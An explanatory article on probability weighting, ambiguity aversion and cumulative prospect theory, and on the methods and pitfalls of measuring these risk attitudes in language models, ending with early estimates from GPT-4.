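# Measuring Probability Weighting and Ambiguity Attitudes in AI Agents

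## What are probability weighting and ambiguity attitudes?

Probability weighting is the tendency to give a known probability more or less weight in a choice than its size warrants. An ambiguity attitude is a liking or dislike for bets whose probabilities are unknown. The first concerns risk, where the chooser knows the probability of every outcome, as with a fair die, and the second concerns ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown or only partly known, as with a new drug that few patients have taken. Economists and psychologists developed both ideas, and the experiments that measure them, by studying people. Researchers now put the same kinds of question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but it is much less clear whether the results can be interpreted the same way for a model as for a person.

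### A 10% chance of $100

Suppose an agent can choose between a sure $14 and a 10% chance of $100. The second option is a lottery, which in this literature means any option that pays stated amounts with stated probabilities. A lottery's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and equals its average payout over many plays. Here it is 0.10 × $100 + 0.90 × $0 = $10. An agent that chooses by expected value alone is risk neutral and would take the $14.

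Some people prefer the lottery, even though it pays less on average. Economists describe the difference with the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds just as good as the lottery. It is $10 for the risk-neutral agent and more than $14 for someone who turns down the $14. Experimenters usually find it by offering the same lottery against a series of sure amounts and noting where the subject switches.

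The classical explanation of such differences is expected utility theory, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from axioms in 1944. Each amount of money x has a utility u(x), and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The theory attributes the differences to utility curvature, which is how the value of an extra dollar changes as the payoff grows. If utility is the square root of money, each extra dollar is worth less than the last. The lottery has an expected utility of 0.10 × 10 = 1, which is also the utility of $1, so this agent would swap the lottery for any sure amount above $1. If utility is the square of money, each extra dollar is worth more than the last, and the certainty equivalent rises to about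 $32.

So an exponent somewhat above 1 would explain why a person turns down the $14. But the same exponent implies that this person values a 90% chance of $100 at more than $90, and most people who like long shots don't value it that highly. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) gives a sharper example. Someone may prefer a sure $100,000 to a coin toss for $300,000, and also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of $300,000 to a two-in-a-million chance of $100,000. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires u($100,000) to be more than half of u($300,000) and the second requires it to be less than half, so no utility function can explain both.

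Probability weighting resolves the contradiction. A probability weighting function, w(p), converts a stated probability p into the weight it carries in the choice. If w(0.1) is larger than 0.1, the lottery can be worth more than $10 to someone even though each extra dollar is worth less to her than the last. She may still know that she has a nine in ten chance of losing.

Loss aversion is another reason to depart from expected value, and it matters only when a loss is possible. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, asked people how large a prize they would need to accept an even chance of winning it or losing $100. The median answer was $202. Curved utility has trouble explaining this, because a person's utility should be nearly linear over such small sums. The natural explanation is that value has a kink at the reference point, usually the status quo, so that a loss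 hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, stress that this asymmetry is distinct from the curvature on either side of the kink. The opening choice involves no losses, so loss aversion cannot explain any answer to it.

### The 1992 formulas and the human estimates

Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman set out in the 1992 paper, combines all three. Its value function is

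v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β set the curvature and λ sets the loss aversion. The weighting function for gains is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and the one for losses has the same form with a parameter δ in place of γ. When γ is 1, w(p) equals p. A lottery with a single prize is worth w(p) × v(x).

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these parameters from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were each paid a flat $25 to spend three one-hour sessions choosing between lotteries and sure amounts. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, the median λ was 2.25, and the medians of γ and δ were 0.61 and 0.69. Researchers most often compare language models against these estimates.

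When γ is 0.61, the weights of a 10% and a 90% chance depend on 0.1^0.61, which is 0.245, and 0.9^0.61, which is 0.938. Their sum, 1.183, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.318. So w(0.1) is 0.245/1.318, or about 0.19, and w(0.9) is 0.938/1.318, or about 0.71. A 10% chance gets a weight nearly twice its probability, and a 90% chance gets a weight about a fifth below its probability. The table shows how curvature and weighting affect certainty equivalents, first separately and then together.

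| Chance of $100 | Expected value | w(p) | Certainty equivalent, curvature only | Weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | 0.19 | $7 | $19 | $15 |
| 50% | $50 | 0.42 | $45 | $42 | $37 |
| 90% | $90 | 0.71 | $89 | $71 | $68 |

For the 10% chance, curvature lowers the gamble's value, but weighting raises it by more. The gamble is worth about $14.80 to an agent with the median parameters, so the agent narrowly turns down the $14. For the 90% chance, curvature and weighting both lower the gamble's value. The students' median for the coin toss was $36, close to the formula's $37.

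The curve of w(p) is shaped like a backwards S. It lies above the diagonal at low probabilities, crosses it at about one third, and stays below it until certainty. It is steep at both ends and shallow in between. Raising the probability from 0 to 10% adds 0.19 to the weight, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.29, but raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 0.05. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this shape to diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability matters less the further it is from the nearer of two reference points, impossibility and certainty.

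For losses the curve is similar but a little straighter, with w(0.1) at about 0.17 and w(0.9) at about 0.77, and its effects on risk taking reverse. An agent with the median parameters would pay about $13 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $100, which is why insurance can sell at a profit. It would also rather face a 90% chance of losing $100 than give up $80 for certain. Excluding risk-neutral choices, the students mostly sought risk for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoided it for likely gains and unlikely losses. Twenty-two of the 25 showed all four parts of this fourfold pattern. Single answers were noisy, however. When a lottery was repeated in another session, the correlation across subjects between the old and new certainty equivalents averaged only 0.55.

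When a lottery has several prizes, weighting each probability separately can make an agent prefer an option that is never better and sometimes worse. The 1992 theory avoids this by weighting the chance of getting at least a given amount, which is why it is called "cumulative". Suppose a lottery pays $100 with probability 10%, $50 with probability 80%, and otherwise nothing. The $100 prize gets a weight of w(0.1), or about 0.19. The $50 prize gets w(0.9) − w(0.1), or about 0.53. The remaining weight, about 0.29, goes to winning nothing. The unlikely best and worst outcomes therefore get more weight than their probabilities, and the middle outcome gets less.

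### Prelec's two parameters

A single parameter has to do two jobs. Lowering γ bends the curve more, but it also moves the point where the curve crosses the diagonal. Prelec derived a form that separates them:

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α).

(These letters are unrelated to the exponents of the value function.) α controls how strongly the weight responds to changes in probability. When α = 1 and β = 1, the function is a straight line. As α falls towards zero, the curve flattens into a step, so every probability between 0 and 1 gets nearly the same weight. Raising β moves the curve down, which lowers the weight of every probability between 0 and 1 and makes an agent more pessimistic about gains.

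With β fixed at 1, the curve crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 0.37, whatever α is. If α is 0.65, for example, w(0.1) is 0.18 and w(0.9) is 0.79. Raising β to 1.2 lowers these values to 0.13 and 0.76 and moves the crossing point from 0.37 to 0.19. Someone who fitted only a one-parameter curve to an agent with β = 1.2 could easily mistake pessimism for a poor sense of probability.

### How firm are the human values?

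The 1992 estimates came from 25 students, a small sample for a universal standard. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers. Mean sensitivity to probability, the counterpart of Prelec's α, was 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. Mean elevation was 0.98, almost exactly neutral. The mean utility exponent for gains was 0.67, which implies more curvature than the 1992 estimate of 0.88. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) found a mean loss aversion coefficient of 1.955 across 607 estimates.

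The direction of the distortion is therefore well established. Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% probability that a future study will again find people too insensitive to probability. Estimates of the distortion's size differ widely between studies, and the recorded features of the studies explain only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The best predictor of the parameters is the method used to elicit them, which should not matter if they measure a stable preference.

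Some economists suspect that probability weighting comes from the effort of handling probabilities rather than from a preference. On this view, people fall back on a middling answer when the effort is too much. Imai and colleagues cite experiments published by Oprea in 2024, in which people showed much the same insensitivity in tasks that were equally complicated but involved no risk. They also cite work in which the insensitivity vanished when people who had already read a lottery's odds saw samples drawn from it. The formulas still summarise behaviour, but a fitted γ of 0.61 does not explain why an agent behaves that way.

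### Ellsberg's two urns

So far we have assumed that the chooser knows the odds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) considered a chooser who doesn't. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 balls, all red or black, in a proportion she doesn't know. She picks an urn and wins $100 if a ball drawn from it has the winning colour. Many people prefer the 50-50 urn when the winning colour is red, and still prefer it when the winning colour is black.

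Each answer looks sensible alone, but no single probability fits both. In the standard theory for unknown odds, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, a rational person acts as if she had a subjective probability for every event and maximised expected utility. Let p be her probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If she prefers the known urn when betting on red, p must be below 0.5. If she also prefers it when betting on black, 1 − p must be below 0.5, which contradicts the first condition because it puts p above 0.5.

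Curvature, loss aversion and probability weighting cannot explain her choices either. Every bet has the same $100 prize and no possible loss, so the value function does not affect her choices. A weighting function always gives a larger probability a larger weight, so w(0.5) > w(p) still implies that 0.5 > p, which leads to the same contradiction. Ambiguity attitudes therefore have to be measured separately from probability weighting. One common method is to find the known chance of winning that someone considers as good as a bet on the unknown urn. If that chance is 40% for red and 40% for black, the two add up to 80%, and the 20-point shortfall from 100% measures the dislike of ambiguity.

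People typically prefer the known urn, but how many do so depends a good deal on the experiment. *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?* (Chen, 2024) cites a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which 80% of subjects still avoided the ambiguous bet after receiving advice about the paradox. *Ambiguity attitudes and social interactions* (Charness, Karni and Levin, 2013) let people pick the events they bet on and found that a large majority were neutral towards ambiguity and only a few were averse to it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed 154 people who repeatedly divided money between three outcomes, one with a known probability of one third and two with unknown probabilities. On average, they were mildly averse to ambiguity. A model with ambiguity aversion better described the choices of 43% of them, while a model that assigned a single probability to each outcome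 better described those of 45%.

Aydogan, Berger and Théroude (2023), in *More Ambiguous or More Complex?*, note that people also commonly seek ambiguity when the event is unlikely or the bet involves losses. Imagine an urn with balls of ten colours in unknown proportions. Symmetry suggests a chance of about 10% for any one colour, yet many people would rather bet on that colour than take a known 10% chance. As in the fourfold pattern under risk, people treat unlikely events as likelier than they are and likely events as less likely, but they do so more strongly when the odds are unknown. Not every data set shows this pattern, and the evidence is less consistent for losses than for likely gains. Still, a single bet at even odds cannot reveal an agent's whole attitude to ambiguity.

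### Attitudes and beliefs

A belief is a judgement of how likely something is, and an attitude is how an agent uses that judgement when choosing. Someone who refuses to bet on red from the unknown urn may believe that it holds few red balls, in which case we learn nothing from her refusal about her attitude to ambiguity. Ellsberg also offers a bet on black to rule this out, because someone who expected few red balls would find that bet attractive. People also tend to be indifferent about which colour they bet on, which suggests that they see the two as equally likely. Ellsberg described the distinction by saying that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their own best estimates, "without actually expecting the worst".

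Suspicion is harder to exclude as an explanation for ambiguity aversion. Chen argues that in the usual experiment somebody else knows what is in the urn, and that it is usually sensible to avoid betting against someone better informed. A subject who thinks the experimenter has stacked the urn against her will refuse to bet on either red or black, which looks exactly like ambiguity aversion. When Chen removed the experimenter's advantage by having other subjects fill the urn, people preferred the ambiguous bet. Other attempts to remove suspicion have had mixed results. Oechssler and Roomets used a device to fill the urn that volunteers had built without knowing its purpose, and most of their subjects still avoided the urn. At least some of the aversion therefore seems to remain when there is no opponent, but distrust probably accounts for part of its usual size.

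### Language models as choosers

A language model starts as a base model, which engineers train only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that came next. All later training is called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on examples of requests and good replies, so that it answers a question instead of extending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare answers, engineers train a separate model to predict which ones people prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score highly. Reasoning training rewards the model for getting tasks right, often in mathematics or programming, where a program can check the result. A reasoning model generates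 intermediate reasoning before it answers.

Developers do not usually choose a model's risk attitude at any of these stages. A model could still pick one up from the human choices described in its training text, from raters who like cautious answers, or from practice at calculating expected values. These influences would produce different attitudes, so there is no good reason to assume that a model will resemble the students tested in 1992.

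These attitudes matter most when the model acts for someone else, who bears the results. Suppose an agent with the 1992 median parameters faces the opening choice a thousand times on a client's behalf. It takes the lottery every time, and the client ends up with about $10,000 when she could have had $14,000 for certain. Clients don't always want risk neutrality either, since a pensioner may be glad to give up some expected return for safety. Under ambiguity, an agent might keep recommending an old treatment that works half the time over a new one whose success rate is uncertain but has a best estimate of 60%. Some patients would want that and others would not. Human advisers differ, so some of their leanings cancel out across many clients, whereas copies of one model would tend to lean the same way.

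## How is probability weighting measured in a language model?

Researchers can learn very little about w(p) from a single choice, so they infer it from many choices between lotteries and sure amounts. They vary the chance of winning and the prize across the lotteries, and find the certainty equivalent of each. Then they fit a utility curve and a weighting function jointly to the choices, and report how much the estimates could change without making the fit noticeably worse. Economists developed this procedure for people, and most of it carries over to language models, but collecting the answers and interpreting their spread work differently.

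### Finding the certainty equivalents

The usual method is a multiple price list, a series of choices between one lottery and rising sure amounts. Suppose the lottery is a 10% chance of $100 and the sure amounts run from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. An agent with the 1992 median parameters values this lottery at about $14.80, so it picks the lottery over $10 but takes $15 over the lottery. The researcher sees only this switching point, so she concludes that the certainty equivalent lies between $10 and $15 and usually records the midpoint, $12.50.

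The spacing of the list limits what she can learn, because this answer fits a certainty equivalent of either $10 or $15. If the utility exponent is 0.88, $15 implies a γ of about 0.60, close to the human median, while $10 implies about 0.85, a much milder distortion. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) works out the limit for a well-known Zurich experiment in which each list had 20 equally spaced sure amounts. The spacing alone gives each certainty equivalent a standard deviation of about 1.4% of the gap between the two prizes, or $1.44 for a lottery that pays $100 or nothing, so a theory shouldn't get credit for predicting more precisely than that.

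Long lists tire people, but an extra row takes a language model only a little more computing. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) uses three lists with sure amounts from $0 to $10 in steps of $1, and five with larger stakes. The longest of these five has 91 rows, from $0 to $900, and the one with the highest stakes runs from $1 million to $12 million. People saw whole lists, while the language models received each row as a separate request for advice. The score for each list is the certainty equivalent minus the expected value, divided by either the prize or the expected value. This score summarizes well how much an agent likes risk, but it doesn't separate utility curvature from probability weighting.

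Asking row by row can also expose inconsistency. A person who sees the whole list will usually switch only once, if only to keep the answers neat. A language model that answers each row separately may choose $10 over the lottery and then choose the lottery over $12. It then has no single switching point, so it is better to fit all its choices than to pick one switch.

In some lists, the agent chooses between two lotteries in each row. In one from *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025), option K pays $40 with probability 30% and $10 otherwise. Option U pays a prize with probability 10% and $5 otherwise, and the prize rises from $68 to $1,700 over 14 rows. K has an expected value of $19, so a risk-neutral agent switches to U when the prize passes $145, in the seventh row. An agent with the median human parameters switches in the fourth row, at $93, because it overweights the 10% chance.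 An agent with the same utility curvature but no probability weighting would switch in the eighth row, at $185.

A quicker method is to ask the language model directly for its certainty equivalent, as in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025). However, the model may treat the question as arithmetic and return the expected value, even if its choices would imply a different amount. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) compared stated certainty equivalents with choices in Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. In the choice version, the model picked between two random gambles over $0, $50 and $100, and the gamble it picked was then paired with a new random one, for 3,000 rounds. The picked gambles showed finer gradations in the model's preferences than the stated amounts did.

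### Separating curvature from weighting

Suppose an agent's certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of $100 is $40. Power utility can explain this without probability weighting if the exponent α satisfies 0.5 × 100^α = 40^α, which gives α ≈ 0.76. Linear utility with w(0.5) = 0.40 fits equally well, since 0.40 × $100 = $40. Repeating the question a thousand times would make the $40 estimate more precise but would not help distinguish between the two explanations.

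Suppose the same agent values a 10% chance of $100 at $14. Utility curvature alone predicts 100 × 0.1^(1/0.76), or about $4.77, which is far too low. Linear utility fits this value if w(0.1) = 0.14. A combination of curvature and probability weighting also fits: an exponent of 0.76, with w(0.5) = 0.50 and w(0.1) = 0.23, predicts $40 for the 50% chance and $14 for the 10% chance.

| Lottery | Curvature only | Weighting only | Both |
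|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 10% chance of $100, otherwise nothing | $4.77 | $14 | $14 |
| 50% chance of $100, otherwise $50 | $74 | $70 | $74 |

The second lottery shows that the agent weights probabilities, and the third shows how much of its caution comes from utility curvature. Larger prizes could not replace the third lottery. With power utility and a single prize, the certainty equivalent is always the same fraction of the prize, w(p)^(1/α), so a larger exponent with smaller weights can produce the same answers at any stakes. In Prelec's two-parameter form, for example, doubling both β and the utility exponent leaves these certainty equivalents unchanged. The 1992 formula has only one weighting parameter and gives separate estimates from single-prize lotteries, but they depend on the assumed shape of the weighting curve. It is safer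 to include some lotteries whose lower prize is above zero, on lists with steps small enough to tell $70 from $74.

A set of 50/50 gambles cannot measure probability weighting, however many prizes it covers, because it recovers at most w(0.5), one point on the curve. A w(0.5) of 0.42 fits both someone with the 1992 median γ, who gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19, and a pessimist who underweights every probability by w(p) = p^1.25, who gives the same chance a weight of 0.06. The first person would overpay for lottery tickets that the second would refuse even at a fair price.

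Cueva used simulations to measure how often a poor experimental design leads researchers to confuse curvature with probability weighting. He generated certainty equivalents for 50 lotteries from a theory with either curvature alone or weighting alone, added noise, and checked how often standard statistical methods identified the right theory. When the probabilities ran from 10% to 90% and the prizes from 0 to 1, the methods were right at least 95% of the time. When he narrowed the probabilities to between 32% and 42%, close to where Prelec's curve crosses the diagonal, cross-validation identified true probability weighting in only 49% of 10,000 simulated data sets. Narrowing the range of prizes instead caused the opposite mistake, and cross-validation identified true curvature in only 56%.

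Even with a good design, an estimate of w(p) depends on the estimate of the utility function's curvature. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) shows this dependence in its method, which uses the utility function to convert each certainty equivalent into an implied weight, fits a theory of weighting to those weights, and then readjusts the utility exponent. A certainty equivalent of $14 for the 10% chance implies a weight of 0.14 under linear utility, 0.18 with an exponent of 0.88 and 0.23 with an exponent of 0.76. Choosing the exponent in advance therefore partly determines the weighting a study finds.

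### Fitting the choices

The simplest way to estimate all the parameters is to minimise the squared gaps between predicted and observed certainty equivalents. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with separate fits for gains and losses. But the method discards information about how firmly an agent prefers one option to another. An agent that takes the lottery 55 times in 100 just below the switching point looks the same as one that takes it every time.

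A logistic choice rule uses that information. For a lottery that pays x with probability p, set against a sure amount c,

P(choose the lottery) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ[w(p)v(x) − v(c)])).

When the two options have equal value, the agent chooses each with probability one half. θ sets how sharply the choice responds to a difference in value. Choices are noisy when θ is low, and the agent picks the higher-valued option more consistently as θ rises. For any set of parameters, the rule assigns a probability to each of the agent's actual choices, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood. A computer then searches for the utility exponent, weighting parameters and θ that together maximize the likelihood.

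A moderate amount of noise in an agent's choices makes the parameters easier to estimate. Suppose an agent maximises expected value without error and chooses between a 10% chance of $100 and sure amounts that vary in steps of $1. It takes the lottery over $9 in all 20 trials and refuses it for $11 in all 20. With linear utility, any w(0.1) between 0.09 and 0.11 fits these choices perfectly, and the data put no upper limit on θ. If θ were 5, the agent would make a mistake at $9 about once in 150 trials, so 20 trials without a mistake are too few to distinguish a θ of 5 from one of 1,000. The likelihood keeps rising slightly as θ grows, so the usual standard errors are not valid, because they depend on the likelihood having a peak.

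In practice researchers cap θ. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), which fits prospect theory to the choices of people and language models, restricts every parameter to the range from 0.01 to 1,000. A perfect maximiser of expected value ends up with a θ, which the paper calls decisiveness, of about 1,000. An estimate at the limit means that the agent made no visible errors on that list, but the exact number is arbitrary. More rows near the switching point, or lotteries whose values are closer together, would make θ easier to estimate.

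Choices between two losses also can't separate the loss aversion parameter λ from the decisiveness parameter θ. λ multiplies both values and θ multiplies the difference between them, so the choices depend only on λ × θ. In these choices, an agent with λ = 2 and θ = 1 behaves exactly like one with λ = 1 and θ = 2. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* therefore drops λ from its main specification and estimates separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses. To measure loss aversion separately, researchers need gambles that mix gains with losses.

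The logistic rule can also mislead about strong risk aversion. Suppose an agent's utility is x^(1−r)/(1−r), or the logarithm of x when r = 1, so that a larger r means more risk aversion. The agent chooses between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or $20, and θ is 20. The rule predicts that it takes the gamble 10% of the time when r is 1, 45% when r is 2 and almost 50% when r is 3. The most risk-averse agent seems to choose almost at random because the differences between its utilities have shrunk towards zero. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, avoid this problem with a utility function that is linear in the risk aversion parameter. They credit Apesteguia and Ballester with identifying the problem in 2018. Another solution is to apply the logistic rule to the dollar difference between the certainty equivalent and the sure amount, because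 that difference keeps growing as r rises.

### What changes when the subject is a language model

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the chance of producing a token is proportional to exp(score/τ). Whoever runs the model can usually set the temperature τ. If the answer is a single letter, the odds of A against B depend only on the gap between their scores divided by τ. Buchanan and Foster prove that this matches the logistic choice rule exactly. If A's score is 2 higher than B's, the model has an 88% chance of answering A at a temperature of 1, and a 98% chance at 0.5. At a temperature of 0 the model always answers A, so the researcher learns which option scores higher but not by how much.

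So a fitted θ reflects both the language model's own sensitivity and the temperature that the experimenter chose. Two studies that run the same model at different temperatures should report different values of θ even if nothing else differs. Buchanan and Foster hold the temperature at 1 throughout. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 12 published experiments and found that three used a temperature of 0, five used 1 and one used 0.7. They recommend the provider's default temperature, with a fixed random seed so that others can replicate the results.

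If the provider reveals token probabilities, researchers can read the chance of each choice directly instead of estimating it from repeated answers. If the true chance of choosing the lottery is 70%, 100 sampled answers estimate it with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, whereas the token probabilities give the 70% in one call. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that the two methods give the same estimate on average when the temperature is 1 and every token remains eligible, and that reading the probabilities gives the less variable estimate. In their test, which estimated how purchases respond to price, reading the probabilities needed about a twentieth of the computing that sampling did.

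Reasoning models need more care because the text they write before answering affects the probabilities at the final answer. If a model writes that the lottery has the higher expected value, its probability of then choosing the lottery may be close to 100%, while a run that reasons differently might end close to 0%. Sun and Zhang read the probabilities at the token that settles the choice and average them over many runs, but this has little advantage over counting the answers if every run ends near 0% or 100%. Some studies avoid the issue by excluding reasoning. The prompt in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* includes the instruction "Please DO NOT REASON", and Buchanan and Foster test only models that answer immediately. Their estimates describe a model's first response, which may differ from what the same model would choose after working out the expected values.

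The order of the options matters far more with language models than it usually does with people. Buchanan and Foster offered 12 language models pairs of identical portfolios labelled A and B. An unbiased model would split its answers evenly, but nine of the 12 gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average. The standard remedy is to randomise the order, which stops the bias from favouring the lottery or the sure amount but makes the agent look less decisive than it is. If a model's score for the lottery is 1 higher than for the sure amount, and option A gets a bonus of 3 for coming first, the model picks the lottery 98% of the time when the lottery is A and 12% when it is B, an average of 55%. Without the bonus, it would pick the lottery 73% of the time. Buchanan and Foster instead present each pair in both orders and take half the difference between the two A-minus-B score gaps.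 Here that gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, the true difference between the scores for the lottery and the sure amount. The correction works as long as the bonus is the same size in both orders.

Whether the model should see its earlier answers is less settled. Wang and colleagues recommend asking questions one after another in a single conversation, because that resembles a human session. They tested four language models on sets of 25 investment decisions and scored the consistency of the choices from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function could explain them all. When all 25 questions came in one prompt, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.98 to 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at or near 1. These results are a good reason not to put all the questions in one prompt, at least with small models, but they don't show that a running conversation is better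 than separate ones. Earlier answers left in view could pull later ones towards them. Zhu and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, start a new conversation for every choice. That seems better for estimation, since the likelihood treats each choice as independent.

Wang and colleagues also advise against multiple-choice answers. Replacing a free allocation with 21 listed options made the two small models less consistent, and in a set of economic games, multiple choice significantly changed 55% of the results they compared. These results may not apply to price lists, which offer only two options per question, but they are a reason to check a few certainty equivalents with an open question.

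Nobody can pay a language model, so all its choices are hypothetical. The students' choices in the 1992 study were also hypothetical, since they earned a flat fee whatever they chose. Wang and colleagues found that describing a payment rule in the prompt made no substantial difference to consistency, but they still suggest including one so that the instructions match those given to people.

Familiar questions are a more serious problem, because a language model could repeat the usual answer from its training data. The best-known gambles in this literature appear in many textbooks, often with the typical human answer. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, test their method on a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000, a standard example since the 1970s. Unfamiliar numbers, such as a 13% chance of $870, are less likely to prompt a memorised answer, although a model trained on text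 about the fourfold pattern could still apply the pattern to them.

Models sometimes refuse to choose, or reply with something other than one of the options. Only four of the 12 studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed reported how often this happened. Dropping these answers is harmless if they are rare and random, but if a model refuses mainly when the stakes are large, the remaining choices no longer represent it. The same problem can occur with token probabilities. In Buchanan and Foster's test, Llama-3.1-70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than A and B, which a researcher would miss by rescaling the probabilities of those two labels to sum to 100%.

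Finally, it makes more sense to treat runs of the same model version, with the same system prompt and settings, as repeated measurements of one subject than as separate subjects. In the games that Wang and colleagues ran, GPT-4o's decisions varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.05 compared with 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The system prompt matters because telling a model to play a person of a given age, sex or occupation significantly changed 36% of the game results.

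More runs narrow the error from random sampling, and at a temperature of 0 that error disappears, but the estimate may still depend heavily on which lotteries and wording the researcher used. A useful confidence interval should reflect that dependence. Researchers can measure it, for example, by re-estimating the parameters on many random resamples of the lotteries and prompts. Buchanan and Foster make a similar point about fits to scores read directly from a model. The scores are fixed for a given prompt, so any scatter around the fitted line comes from the formula's failure to describe the model.

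### When a good fit means little

Rank-dependent utility, the family of theories that includes cumulative prospect theory, can fit many patterns of choice, including some never observed in humans or machines. A close fit may therefore be due more to the formula's flexibility than to the agent's behavior. In *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) proposed a way to measure this flexibility. They generate random artificial agents whose choices meet only minimal standards of sense, and test how well a theory fits them. The theory's restrictiveness is its average error on these agents divided by the average error of a simple baseline. A score near 0 means that the theory can fit almost any of these agents, and a score near 1 means that it fits them no better than the baseline does.

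*Could It Have Fit Anything?* (Fudenberg, Gao and You, 2026) applies the measure to certainty equivalents. It uses artificial agents that never value a lottery above its best prize or below its worst, and never value it less when a prize or the chance of the better prize goes up. Their valuations are otherwise arbitrary. With 100 observations per agent, a version of cumulative prospect theory with three parameters, one for curvature and two for weighting, scored 0.123, which means it removed almost nine tenths of the error left by the expected-value baseline. Holding constant the parameter that raises or lowers the whole weighting curve increased the score to 0.584.

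They then fitted both versions to the answers of 179 people in the Zurich experiment and measured completeness, the share of the achievable improvement over expected value that a theory delivers on answers held back from the fitting. The extra parameter made the theory much more flexible but hardly any more accurate. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to accuracy. A theory with a single parameter for sensitivity to probability was both more restrictive and more accurate than one with two parameters, for curvature and for the height of the weighting curve.

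In the same paper, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the data and asked it for a program that predicts certainty equivalents. The programs it wrote when it could not run code scored 0.328 on restrictiveness, while those it wrote when it could scored 0.025. Their completeness on the human answers was almost identical, at 0.988 and 0.989. So when an AI system does the fitting, a good score on real data isn't enough to tell whether its method would have fit nonsense equally well.

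Testing on held-out choices is necessary, but it matters which ones the researcher holds out. If an agent chooses a lottery over a sure $9 and over a sure $11, predicting its choice at $10 is trivial. A serious test holds out whole lotteries, preferably with probabilities absent from the fitting data. The researcher should also compare the theory's predictions with those of simple rules, such as maximising expected value, always taking the sure amount, or always choosing the first option. If expected value predicts the held-out choices just as well, there is no good reason to interpret the fitted γ as a preference.

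Held-out tests can still favour the wrong theory. Another of Cueva's simulations compared two theories with two parameters each, one allowing only curvature and the other only weighting. When the curvature theory was true, cross-validation chose it only 68% of the time, because the weighting theory was flexible enough to imitate it. Methods that penalise the number of parameters did no better than chance, at 48%. Cueva's criterion, which penalises a theory for the range of data sets it could have fitted, was right 99% of the time. The choice of criterion also matters for real people. Cross-validation assigned 78 of the 179 subjects in the Zurich data to the fullest version of prospect theory and 26 to a version with one weighting parameter and no curvature. Cueva's criterion assigned 15 to the fullest version and 86 to the simpler one.

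Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that the parameter values researchers consider plausible are part of what a theory claims. She found that the formulas alone rule out little conceivable behaviour, but restricting their parameters to the ranges in the human literature rules out most of the rest. With parameters drawn at random from those ranges, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it reaches when fitted to the Zurich data, and expected utility kept 85%. The same approach would make a demanding test of whether a language model weights probabilities as people do. A researcher would predict the model's choices from the human estimates before seeing any of them, rather than fit a curve to the choices and note that γ is below 1.

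## Do language models weight probabilities as people do?

Language models that reason before they answer probably don't weight probabilities as people do. They mostly choose as if w(p) were close to p. For models that answer immediately, the estimates differ in both the direction and the size of the distortion. All the estimates come from a small number of models, and few of the experiments tested probabilities below 10%, where people's weights are most out of proportion to the probabilities.

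### The first estimates

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine language models on 56 lotteries. For each lottery, a model accepted or rejected each of seven sure amounts as an alternative, then did the same with more closely spaced amounts around the point where it switched. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo switched consistently in more than 80% of their answers, so Ross and colleagues fitted the 1992 formulas to these two alone. Neither model distorted the probabilities of gains, for which the median human γ is 0.61. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted low probabilities and underweighted high ones more strongly than people, whose median δ is 0.69.

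There are reasons to doubt both results. The published sample prompt describes a 10% chance of losing $50 and a 90% chance of losing $100, and gives the expected value, −$95. A model can follow the stated expected value without weighing the probabilities, so the straight line for gains is weak evidence about how GPT-4 treats a 10% chance.

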